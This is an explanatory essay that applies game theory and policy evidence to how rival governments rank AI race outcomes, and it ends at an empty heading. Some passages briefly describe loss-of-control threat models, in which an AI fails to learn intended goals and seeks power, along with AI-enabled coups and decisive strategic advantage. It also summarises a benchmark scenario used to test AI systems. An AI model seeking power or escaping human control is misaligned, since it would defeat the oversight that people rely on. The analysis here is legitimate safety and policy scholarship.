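# How the United States, China and Europe rank AI outcomes and risks: the evidence

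## What it means for a government to rank AI outcomes

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Governments in both countries, and in Europe, see these systems as a source of wealth and military strength. Many AI researchers warn that the systems could cause a catastrophe, and some people in the industry want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the heads of several rival firms soon backed him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

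An international effort of that kind would need ways to check that each side keeps its word, and governments that want it to succeed. Many writers on AI diplomacy assume they know whether two rival governments would want to hold back on the most advanced AI if both could. Some think governments fear a catastrophe and lack only reassurance about each other, while others think each government wants to win and would treat any agreement as a trick or a handicap.

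The technology at issue is the frontier model, an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Holding back could mean a pause, a cap on the computing power that developers use for training, or a rule against building a stronger model until the last one has passed certain tests. The details matter a great deal to negotiators, but the question of what governments want only requires that the limit slow a country's leading developers, so that accepting it means giving something up.

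### Four outcomes

International relations textbook chapters, such as W. W. Norton's *Interactions*, define an actor's interest as its ranking of the possible outcomes. If two rival governments each choose whether to accept limits on developing the most advanced AI or press ahead without them, there are four outcomes to rank. Under *mutual restraint*, both accept limits, and in a *mutual race*, both press ahead. A government has a *unilateral lead* when it presses ahead while its rival holds back, and it is *falling behind* when it holds back while its rival presses ahead.

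Each government controls only its own conduct, so the outcome it gets from this list also depends on what its rival does. A government that holds back may get mutual restraint or may fall behind, and it cannot know which when it decides.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic situations for testing AI systems, includes a scenario in which a state must decide whether to accept limits on lethal autonomous weapons. The state's best outcome is to accelerate while its rival keeps to the limits, which gives it a decisive edge in the air. The second best is for both sides to accept verified limits, which brings rough military parity and fewer accidents. An arms race is third, and by far the worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival quietly builds swarms of drones. Many people assume that governments rank AI outcomes this way. But if a government feared the technology enough to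 prefer shared limits to its own lead, it would have no reason to cheat on a rival that kept to those limits, and diplomacy would be a different and easier task.

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) sorted conflicts between states by how each side ranks the four outcomes. He showed that these rankings largely determine whether cooperation is possible, difficult or pointless. Game theorists have names for the common rankings, and a numerical example shows how they arise.

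### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance of a global catastrophe when one government races alone, and *q* the chance when both race. Suppose each government values the outcomes as follows.

- Mutual restraint: 60
- Unilateral lead: (1 − *p*) · 100 − *p* · 1000
- Mutual race: (1 − *q*) · 40 − *q* · 1000
- Falling behind: −*p* · 1000

A government that leads alone gains 100 if all goes well. If two governments race, each gains only 40, because neither ends up ahead and both have spent heavily. Restraint brings slower but safer progress, worth 60. In a catastrophe, everyone loses 1000, including a government that had no part in causing it. The side that falls behind therefore carries this risk even though it gains nothing from the technology.

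That last feature sets AI apart from the nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. When both sides have a nuclear force that can survive an attack, a state that waits keeps the peace. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not change the likelihood of catastrophe, because the rival's system is as dangerous as the state's own would have been. In the formulas above, by contrast, a government that drops out of a race reduces the danger from *q* to *p*, though not to zero.

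| What leaders believe | Mutual restraint | Unilateral lead | Mutual race | Falling behind | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 3% | 60 | 78 | 8.8 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *p* = 5%, *q* = 6% | 60 | 45 | −22.4 | −50 | Stag hunt |
| *p* = 2%, *q* = 7% | 60 | 78 | −32.8 | −20 | Chicken |
| *p* = *q* = 0, restraint worth only 30 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 0 | Deadlock |

The first row is a **prisoner's dilemma**, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If its rival holds back, a government gets 78 by racing and 60 by holding back. If its rival races, the government gets 8.8 by racing and −20 by holding back. So both race and get 8.8 each, when they could have had 60 each. A treaty between governments with this ranking needs inspections and penalties, because each would gain by breaking it.

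In the second row the danger is only a few percentage points higher, but that is enough to make the game a **stag hunt**, or trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but races if it expects the other to race. The name comes from a story in which hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. A government that is sure its rival will hold back now does the same, because restraint gives it 60 and racing gives it 45. A government that expects its rival to race also races, because racing gives it −22.4 and restraint gives it −50. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 65 per cent.

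**Chicken**, the third row, is named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Leading alone is again the best outcome (78), but a mutual race is now so dangerous that falling behind (−20) is better than joining it (−32.8). Each government therefore wants to convince the other that it will never stop. If both do so by making it impossible for themselves to stop, they end up in a mutual race, which both rank last.

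The last row describes governments that see no risk of catastrophe and expect little from restraint. They prefer a mutual race (40) to mutual restraint (30). This is **deadlock**, a game in which both sides prefer the race, so neither better inspections nor more trust would lead to an agreement. Oye adds that a single government with this preference is enough to rule out a bargain, however much the other wants one.

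Oye also passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two states failed to reach a shared goal. In three of the four rows above, two governments can end up in an AI race and stay there, since neither gains by stopping alone. A race is therefore weak evidence of what the governments want. They may prefer racing, or they may both want to stop but not trust each other to do so.

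Deadlock can be fragile, though. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for any single round have the deadlock order, so two reckless players do better than two careful ones. But reckless play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two reckless players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the final loss. Once the chance of that loss passes about 13 per cent, the careful pair does better. The deadlock in the table ends much sooner, because with restraint worth 30, a mutual race is worth less than restraint once *q* reaches about 1 per cent.

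### Where the order changes

Two comparisons decide which game the governments are playing, as long as restraint is worth 60. The first is between restraint and a lead when the rival holds back. A lone lead is worth (1 − *p*) · 100 − *p* · 1000, which simplifies to 100 − 1100*p*. Setting this equal to 60 gives

*p* = 40 / 1100, or about 3.6 per cent.

Below that figure, a government would rather lead than agree to mutual restraint. Above it, the danger of leading outweighs the advantage, even if its rival has stopped.

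The threshold depends on the stakes and equals (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *D*), where *L* is the value of leading, *R* is the value of restraint and *D* is the loss in a catastrophe. A leader who counts a catastrophe as ten times worse, at 10,000, will give up the lead at a risk of only 0.4 per cent. One who puts the loss at 200, perhaps thinking of a terrible accident from which the country would recover, will accept a risk of up to 13 per cent. Two leaders could therefore agree on every probability and still rank the outcomes differently.

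The second comparison is between racing and falling behind when the rival races. Racing is better if 40 − 1040*q* is greater than −1000*p*. At *p* = 2 per cent this holds until *q* reaches about 5.8 per cent, and at *p* = 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 8.7 per cent. In both cases, a second racer has to add nearly four percentage points of danger before a government would prefer falling behind to racing. If *p* and *q* both pass their thresholds (say 5 and 10 per cent), restraint is better whatever the rival does, and each government would hold back without a treaty.

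Governments choose more than once, which Fudenberg and Koh's model captures and the single-choice game does not. In the model, two firms set their speed at every moment while a safety threshold advances steadily, and the chance of disaster rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of that threshold. Among strategies that respond to the current state of play, racing is the only stable pattern when the danger is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both are stable, much as in the stag hunt. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The players are companies that care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might carry over to the United States and China, and they note that players who also counted the harm to society would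 find pacing easier.

All the figures in the table are invented to show the mechanism. Nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth to Beijing or Washington, and published models that assign payoffs to the two countries, such as Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also rely on assumed values. Oye points out that in a game played only once, only the order of the outcomes matters. To tell whether two governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, an observer needs to know only whether each government prefers the outcome scored 78 or the one scored 60.

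### What leaders believe

Leaders act on their own estimates of *p* and *q*, which may differ from the true values. If the true chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and a president believes it is 1 per cent, the president will act on 1 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost everything. It argues that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest if losing control would do enough harm, but that governments respond to the harm they perceive.

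The two governments may perceive different payoffs. Suppose one believes the figures in the second row of the table and its rival believes those in the first. The rival races whatever happens. The more worried government expects this and races too, because it prefers −22.4 to −50. An outside observer would see two eager competitors, although one would gladly have stopped. It therefore makes sense to estimate each government's ranking separately.

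Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested the common view that the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma by studying how each superpower ranked the possible outcomes. He surveyed the United States Senate, used stand-ins for the Soviet elite because he could not reach its members, and reviewed both sides' political declarations. His data suggested what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side put mutual disarmament first but wrongly believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed. The evidence is much weaker for the Soviet side because he relied on stand-ins. Still, if he was right, the obstacle to disarmament was each superpower's mistaken belief about the other's ranking, which a study that assumed the rankings from the start could not have found.

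A government can take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race is a trust dilemma, but it also describes a hypothetical case in which the United States would go ahead. In that case, the United States could build the system now and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers the resulting Chinese military dominance as bad as loss of control. If the US government cares above all about its own survival, it will build the system because that carries the lower risk.

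The formulas above leave out that fear, since they assign zero to falling behind if no catastrophe occurs. For a government that expects a victorious rival to dominate it, we can replace that zero with −500, which lowers the value of falling behind in the stag hunt row from −50 to −525. The order of the four outcomes stays the same, and mutual restraint still ranks first. But the government now needs to be about 97 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before doing the same makes sense, up from 65 per cent. It might well refuse every treaty on offer while sincerely preferring that both sides stop.

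Speaking of "a government's beliefs" is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their own model, because national policy results from many smaller contests, and a ruling party facing an election may favour short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A preference ranking is best understood as the order that a leadership's decisions would follow, whatever mixture of conviction and bargaining produced it, and it can change when the leadership changes.

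### Two kinds of danger

The word "catastrophe" has so far covered several different events. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, also combines several dangers into a single term for shared harm, including the use of AI to create new weapons, the loss of control over a system, and instability between great powers. This simplifies the algebra, but to work out what governments want, we need to consider new weapons and loss of control separately.

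*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or to make weapons. The AI does what its user asks. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human control with no reliable way to regain it, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Katzke and Futerman explain that developers may fail to specify the right goals, or a system may fail to learn the goals they specified. A capable enough system might then seek power as a means to almost any goal it ended up with.

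The distinction between misuse and loss of control affects how to interpret a government's conduct. A government can do a good deal to prevent misuse, for instance by controlling who gets access to a powerful model, while still developing a stronger one. Such measures show that officials worry about criminals, terrorists or foreign spies, but not that they would prefer mutual restraint to being ahead. Concern about loss of control is harder to reconcile with racing, because the danger comes from the system itself, which the country's own laboratory could build.

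Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the prize and the danger rise together. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence would overwhelm every army on earth must also think that losing control of it would be ruinous. This is a good point, but it does not by itself favour restraint. If the prize and the loss in the worked example both double while restraint stays at 60, the threshold for giving up a lead rises from 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. The argument also needs the premise that such a powerful technology, developed in such a hurry, would be more likely to escape control. A leader who accepts that the stakes are higher but doubts that loss of control is more likely has a reason to race.

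Officials get some of their estimates of these dangers from *safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States followed with its own, inside the federal standards agency NIST. The two are now called the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Roussel and colleagues read the spread of such bodies as a sign that governments increasingly think losing control of AI would be bad for them. That may be right, but a testing body costs little compared with the industry it tests, and a government in any row of the table, even one that wanted only to win, would have reason to find out what its own and its rival's models can do.

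### Five kinds of evidence

A government's ranking of AI outcomes has to be inferred from five kinds of evidence. Strategy documents show which goals a government puts in writing and which take priority when they conflict. Leaders' statements may reveal whether they believe an AI catastrophe is possible, and what kind. Both yield a *stated preference*, a ranking inferred from what a government or official says.

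Spending and export controls can show a government's *revealed preference*, a ranking inferred from actions that require it to give something up. Negotiating positions fall between words and actions, because an offer to accept limits commits a government to little if the other side is sure to refuse, but to a great deal if it might agree. Surveys of officials, experts and the public are the most direct evidence, although the people who answer them seldom make the decisions. Each kind of evidence can mislead. Governments that would race even if their rivals held back (a deadlock) can produce much the same budgets and speeches as governments that would prefer mutual restraint but don't trust each other (a stag hunt without trust). The most useful evidence comes from situations in which the two would act differently, such as when a rival really did offer to hold back, or when a government chose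 restraint even though it had to give something up.

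## Four views of what governments want from AI

Writers on AI diplomacy hold four views of what governments want. The two familiar ones are that governments want to win and that they would hold back if they trusted each other. The other two are that governments care more about other things, such as economic growth and staying in power, and that they have no settled order of preference. Few authors hold exactly one of these views, and authors often cite the same evidence for two of them.

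### Advantage first

According to the advantage-first view, governments expect such large gains from leading in AI, and worry so little about catastrophe, that they race regardless of what their rivals do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why anyone would expect such gains. It calls this account the dominance doctrine and pieces it together from published statements by company heads, former employees and security analysts.

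The doctrine assumes that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and that some time before then AI systems will do most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so even a small lead will grow. The leader can then use its AI to develop missile defences that would stop a nuclear attack, or cyberattacks that would disable an enemy's means of retaliation. At that point it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it can disarm everyone else with little damage to itself, shut down their AI programmes and keep its position indefinitely. The argument also depends on the premise that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it.

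A government that believed all this would rank a unilateral lead far above mutual restraint, and could even see racing as the careful choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in a widely read 2024 essay. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that lead for extra safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes his argument and then attacks it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could also make relations between the great powers more stable.

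Root derives a race from fewer assumptions. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which game theorists usually expect to help cooperation. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up as the race goes on, such as misuse and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The advantage-first view therefore depends on governments discounting catastrophe as well as wanting the advantage.

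Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, because no government would try for sole control of superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. If they are right, no government can secure a unilateral lead. A researcher at RAND disagrees, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

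Most critics of the dominance doctrine dispute that a lead would last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States to the atomic bomb. The reply is that these gaps date from a time when people still did most of the research. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and one of the sharpest critics of talk about a race, finds it plausible that a leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely. Even if the critics are right that racing is unwise, leaders who overrate a lead will still race for it.

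Amadori and colleagues mostly quote people who run or study AI companies. Few of those quoted govern, so their views may not show how real leaders think. The best-known evidence about officials concerns the Biden administration. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a January 2025 report by Axios journalists, who wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, that officials calculated every move to stop China getting there first, and that nothing else mattered.

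This doesn't settle much, because it is a journalists' summary of private conversations and describes a fear of losing at least as much as a wish to win. An official who would gladly have stopped if China stopped, but never expected it to, could have said the same thing. The same administration had also ordered developers to share their safety test results with the government, so it was not ignoring the danger.

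### Restraint preferred but not trusted

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the dominance doctrine for the sake of argument, but argue that these premises count against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments want above all to survive. On these assumptions, they argue, a race would expose each government to war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

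The race could lead to war, because a nuclear-armed state that watched its enemy approach superintelligence would have good reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing, and there is no need to beat it. It might not know about the project, but the project would need so much energy and equipment that secrecy is unlikely. Or it might think it can win, which requires a very close race. In a close race nobody has enough of a lead to take time for safety, which rules out the careful winner Aschenbrenner describes. Espionage adds to the danger, because a rival will keep up if it can steal the leader's work and will have more reason to attack if it cannot.

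Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control depends on speed. If AI improved gradually, other countries would copy the advances or intervene in time, and no one would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the result. They also argue that a system able to overwhelm foreign armies would make it much easier for the few people who ran it to stage a coup at home. They direct this point at Americans who want to race in defence of democracy, though the ruling party in a one-party state might find it just as alarming.

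The paper illustrates the resulting trust dilemma with a table of payoffs. On the reading that fits the text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A government should then hold back if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. The stag hunt in the worked example required a 65 per cent chance, or 97 per cent once falling behind meant domination by the rival. Much of the paper's optimism comes from scoring falling behind only one point below a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that states regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to them.

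Rendall and colleagues also count three dangers, but their list differs: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They are less sure that one nuclear power would attack another over research that looks harmless, and they worry more about miscalculation. Inspectors can count missiles but can't measure AI capability, so two governments could misjudge the balance of power and both go to war expecting to win. A race would also push armed forces to automate decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis.

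The trust argument requires loss of control to be bad enough to outweigh victory. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad that is. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both sides *C*. If its rival pauses, a state should pause as well when

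*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) · (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both sides adopt the same policy, and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *P* = 0.5, *σ* = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. If leaders think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, both sides race. A companion formula gives a second threshold, about 8.9, for a state whose rival is already racing. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, and doubling *σ* cuts the lower threshold to about 0.8.

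The results change when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten and *C* is 2. The leader should then pause regardless of what the follower does, because it has little to gain from hurrying. The follower should race even if the leader has paused, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". This result suggests that the weaker competitor may be harder to bring into an agreement than the stronger one, even if both fear catastrophe equally.

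As signs that governments increasingly fear such a catastrophe, the paper cites the spread of safety institutes, open letters by researchers, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI safety of October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the list leaves out contrary evidence, such as Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order on his first day back in office. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay by the research group behind the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

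That concession points to the weak premise in these papers, which is that governments are rational and well informed. The papers work out what such a government should want, but that alone doesn't show what any actual government wants. Katzke and Futerman say they adopt the premise without arguing for it, because the case for racing assumes it too. That is a fair way to criticise the case for racing, but a president who has never taken superintelligence seriously is not in their trust dilemma. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it.

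Defenders can answer that governments will come to prefer restraint as evidence of the danger becomes harder to ignore. They may be right, but even well-informed officials might keep racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a risk of losing control above ten per cent if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

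In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that investment theory predicts people will delay a decision when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to move before the other side does. That explanation would make the two governments' conduct compatible with sincere fear, but it does not show that they are sincere.

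### Other goals first

Leaders may think less about superintelligence, whether as a prize or a danger, than the advantage-first and trust views assume. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose followers expect AI to take over much human work without producing an unbeatable weapon or an uncontrollable machine. A government that thinks this way sees AI as something like electricity, which brought most of its benefit through wide use, and it mattered little who generated it first. Such a government will want AI to raise growth, and may also want it for regime security (the survival of a ruling party or leadership and its control over society) or technological sovereignty (not depending on foreign suppliers for a technology it considers vital). It can compete fiercely over chips, exports and technical standards without trying to be first to superintelligence.

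People who hold this view rely most on evidence from China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts the long-term development goals of Chinese strategy with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Some American officials also talk about AI this way. David Sacks, as Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". A government can pursue that goal by selling as much as possible, regardless of who builds the most advanced model.

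Even if few governments are racing to superintelligence, many people think they are. Transformer says this is because American companies found the story useful. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI's submission on the government's AI strategy mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal.

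Abiri finds the same pattern among politicians and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than any safeguard could. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, concludes that the cold war framing largely reflects a decision to treat AI as a matter of national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest, saying in another essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

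These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on him when they argue that China is not racing. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article names among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. These ties do not make the history wrong, and much of it rests on public records such as testimony and advertisements.

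A company can have a selfish reason for saying something true, so Zuckerberg's motives do not settle whether he is right. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Chinese companies have ambitions too. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a path towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

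China's conduct might also reflect limited resources. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American competitors and would do badly in a contest of computing power, so they have reason to concentrate on cheap, widely used models whatever the government would prefer. Defenders of the other-goals view can reasonably reply that a government that badly wanted superintelligence could pool the few chips it had, and according to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. This is better evidence of China's goals than low spending is, because pooling chips requires only a decision about priorities. Not pooling them also fits poorly with the model in which the follower has the stronger reason to race. If China is behind and still isn't racing, its leaders probably do not see the winner-takes-all prize that the model assumes.

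Even if the race story began as lobbying, it could now describe what governments want, because officials who believe a fiction act on it. Most critics of the story agree, and this worries them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to hold China back could bring on a conflict and wreck progress towards global safety rules, and Rendall and colleagues think that China may start racing if the story takes hold. The claim that race talk began as lobbying is therefore much better supported than the claim that it has not changed what governments want.

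### No settled ranking

On the fourth view, it may be a mistake to ask what "Washington" or "Beijing" wants, because agencies and factions within each government rank the outcomes differently. The balance between them shifts when governments change or alarming events occur, so there may be no ranking that lasts long enough to base a treaty on.

American policy on chips is the strongest example. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer traces this partly to officials who thought that AGI was coming and that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration still spoke of a race but relaxed some of the controls. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was close, and one White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a harmful distraction. If AGI is not close, the United States has less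 reason to deny a competitor chips and more reason to sell them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when the administration resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. The administration later loosened controls on the more powerful H200 chip too. Rendall and colleagues infer from the repeated loosening that the United States has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

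Even a single official can be hard to classify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in the spring of 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

Events also change perceptions. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made senior Biden officials much more concerned about AGI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, Sacks took it as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's safety order. One government's words can also affect the debate inside another. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at an international AI conference in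 Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Biden's officials and Trump's both wanted to beat China, but they meant different things by it, and they also disagreed about whether to do it by withholding chips or selling them. Under mutual restraint, an official who wants to reach superintelligence first would have to give up that goal, while one who wants the world to buy American technology might lose very little if the limits applied only to the most advanced models.

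A different weakness of this view is that it can fit almost anything a government does. To be worth testing, it has to predict something, such as that policy will change when the people in charge change, even if the rival's behaviour and the technology stay the same. The American record fits that prediction fairly well, but the Chinese record fits it less well. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, says that China's AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier. China's ranking may therefore be much more settled than America's.

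### Where the views part

The four views differ on whether leaders believe AI could cause a catastrophe, whether they would accept limits that also bound their rivals, and whether winning the AI race is their main aim.

| View | Do leaders believe in an AI catastrophe? | Would they accept reciprocal limits? | Is the race their main aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage first | No, or they discount it | Only if neither side could cheat, and perhaps not even then | Yes |
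| Restraint preferred but not trusted | Yes | Yes, given enough confidence in the rival | No, they race out of fear |
| Other goals first | They seldom think about it | Yes, if the limits spare growth and control at home | No |
| No settled ranking | Some do | It depends on who is in charge | For some of them |

A government that puts advantage first can also worry sincerely about misuse, so concern about catastrophe distinguishes the views only when it is about loss of control. The trust view is right only if leaders think loss of control is likely enough that they would give up a lead to prevent it.

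A government's willingness to sign a treaty is weak evidence of which view it holds. The players in Root's opening game both do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual sabotage, so an advantage-first government with that ranking would accept a treaty if inspectors could catch every violation. It would act differently from a government that put mutual restraint first only if cheating could go undetected. Joint safety research is even weaker evidence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Even a government determined to win has a similar reason to help its rival keep AI under control.

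The third disagreement affects what a negotiator should offer. If governments are racing out of fear, they need reassurance about each other, and better inspections might provide it. If they care mainly about growth or regime security, inspections matter less than what the limits cover. Such a government might readily give up superintelligence, which it was not trying to build, but refuse any rule that slowed the spread of ordinary AI through its factories and ministries.

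## What evidence could tell the four views apart

A government that races because it wants to win behaves much like one that races because it fears its rival. Both buy chips, fund laboratories and promise to lead the world. Their rankings can differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. A government in a prisoner's dilemma prefers a unilateral lead to mutual restraint, and one in a stag hunt prefers the reverse. This difference affects what a government does only if it expects its rival to hold back, because a government that expects its rival to race will race under either ranking.

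Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma by the players' motives. In a stag hunt, the only reason to race is defensive, because a player who trusts the others gains nothing by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, players also have an offensive reason. An observer who sees a government racing can't tell whether it has the offensive motive.

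Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the two rankings are equally likely. A government with either ranking would certainly race while its rival races, so ten years of racing don't change the odds. Then the rival stops, inspectors confirm it, and the government keeps racing for another year. The observer might expect this with a probability of 90 per cent from a government with the prisoner's dilemma ranking, and 20 per cent from one with the stag hunt ranking, which might still have doubts about its rival. The odds are now 4.5 to 1 in favour of the prisoner's dilemma, a probability of about 82 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general an observation helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one ranking than the other.

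*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, assumes that countries compete to protect their national interests, not out of a desire for dominance. That may be true of some governments, but it is the point in dispute. Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, criticizes work built on these games for taking preferences as given and neglecting how they form and change. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. Whichever model is best, what a government would do if its rival stopped is a factual question that still needs an answer.

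Governments have the same trouble reading each other. Jervis recalls a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation need fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were planning aggression. Jervis had argued in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, that many conflicts come from such misreadings rather than from a real clash of interests. An American official's account of what Beijing wants, or a Chinese official's account of what Washington wants, is therefore good evidence of that official's fears but poor evidence of the rival's aims.

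### Cheap talk and costly signals

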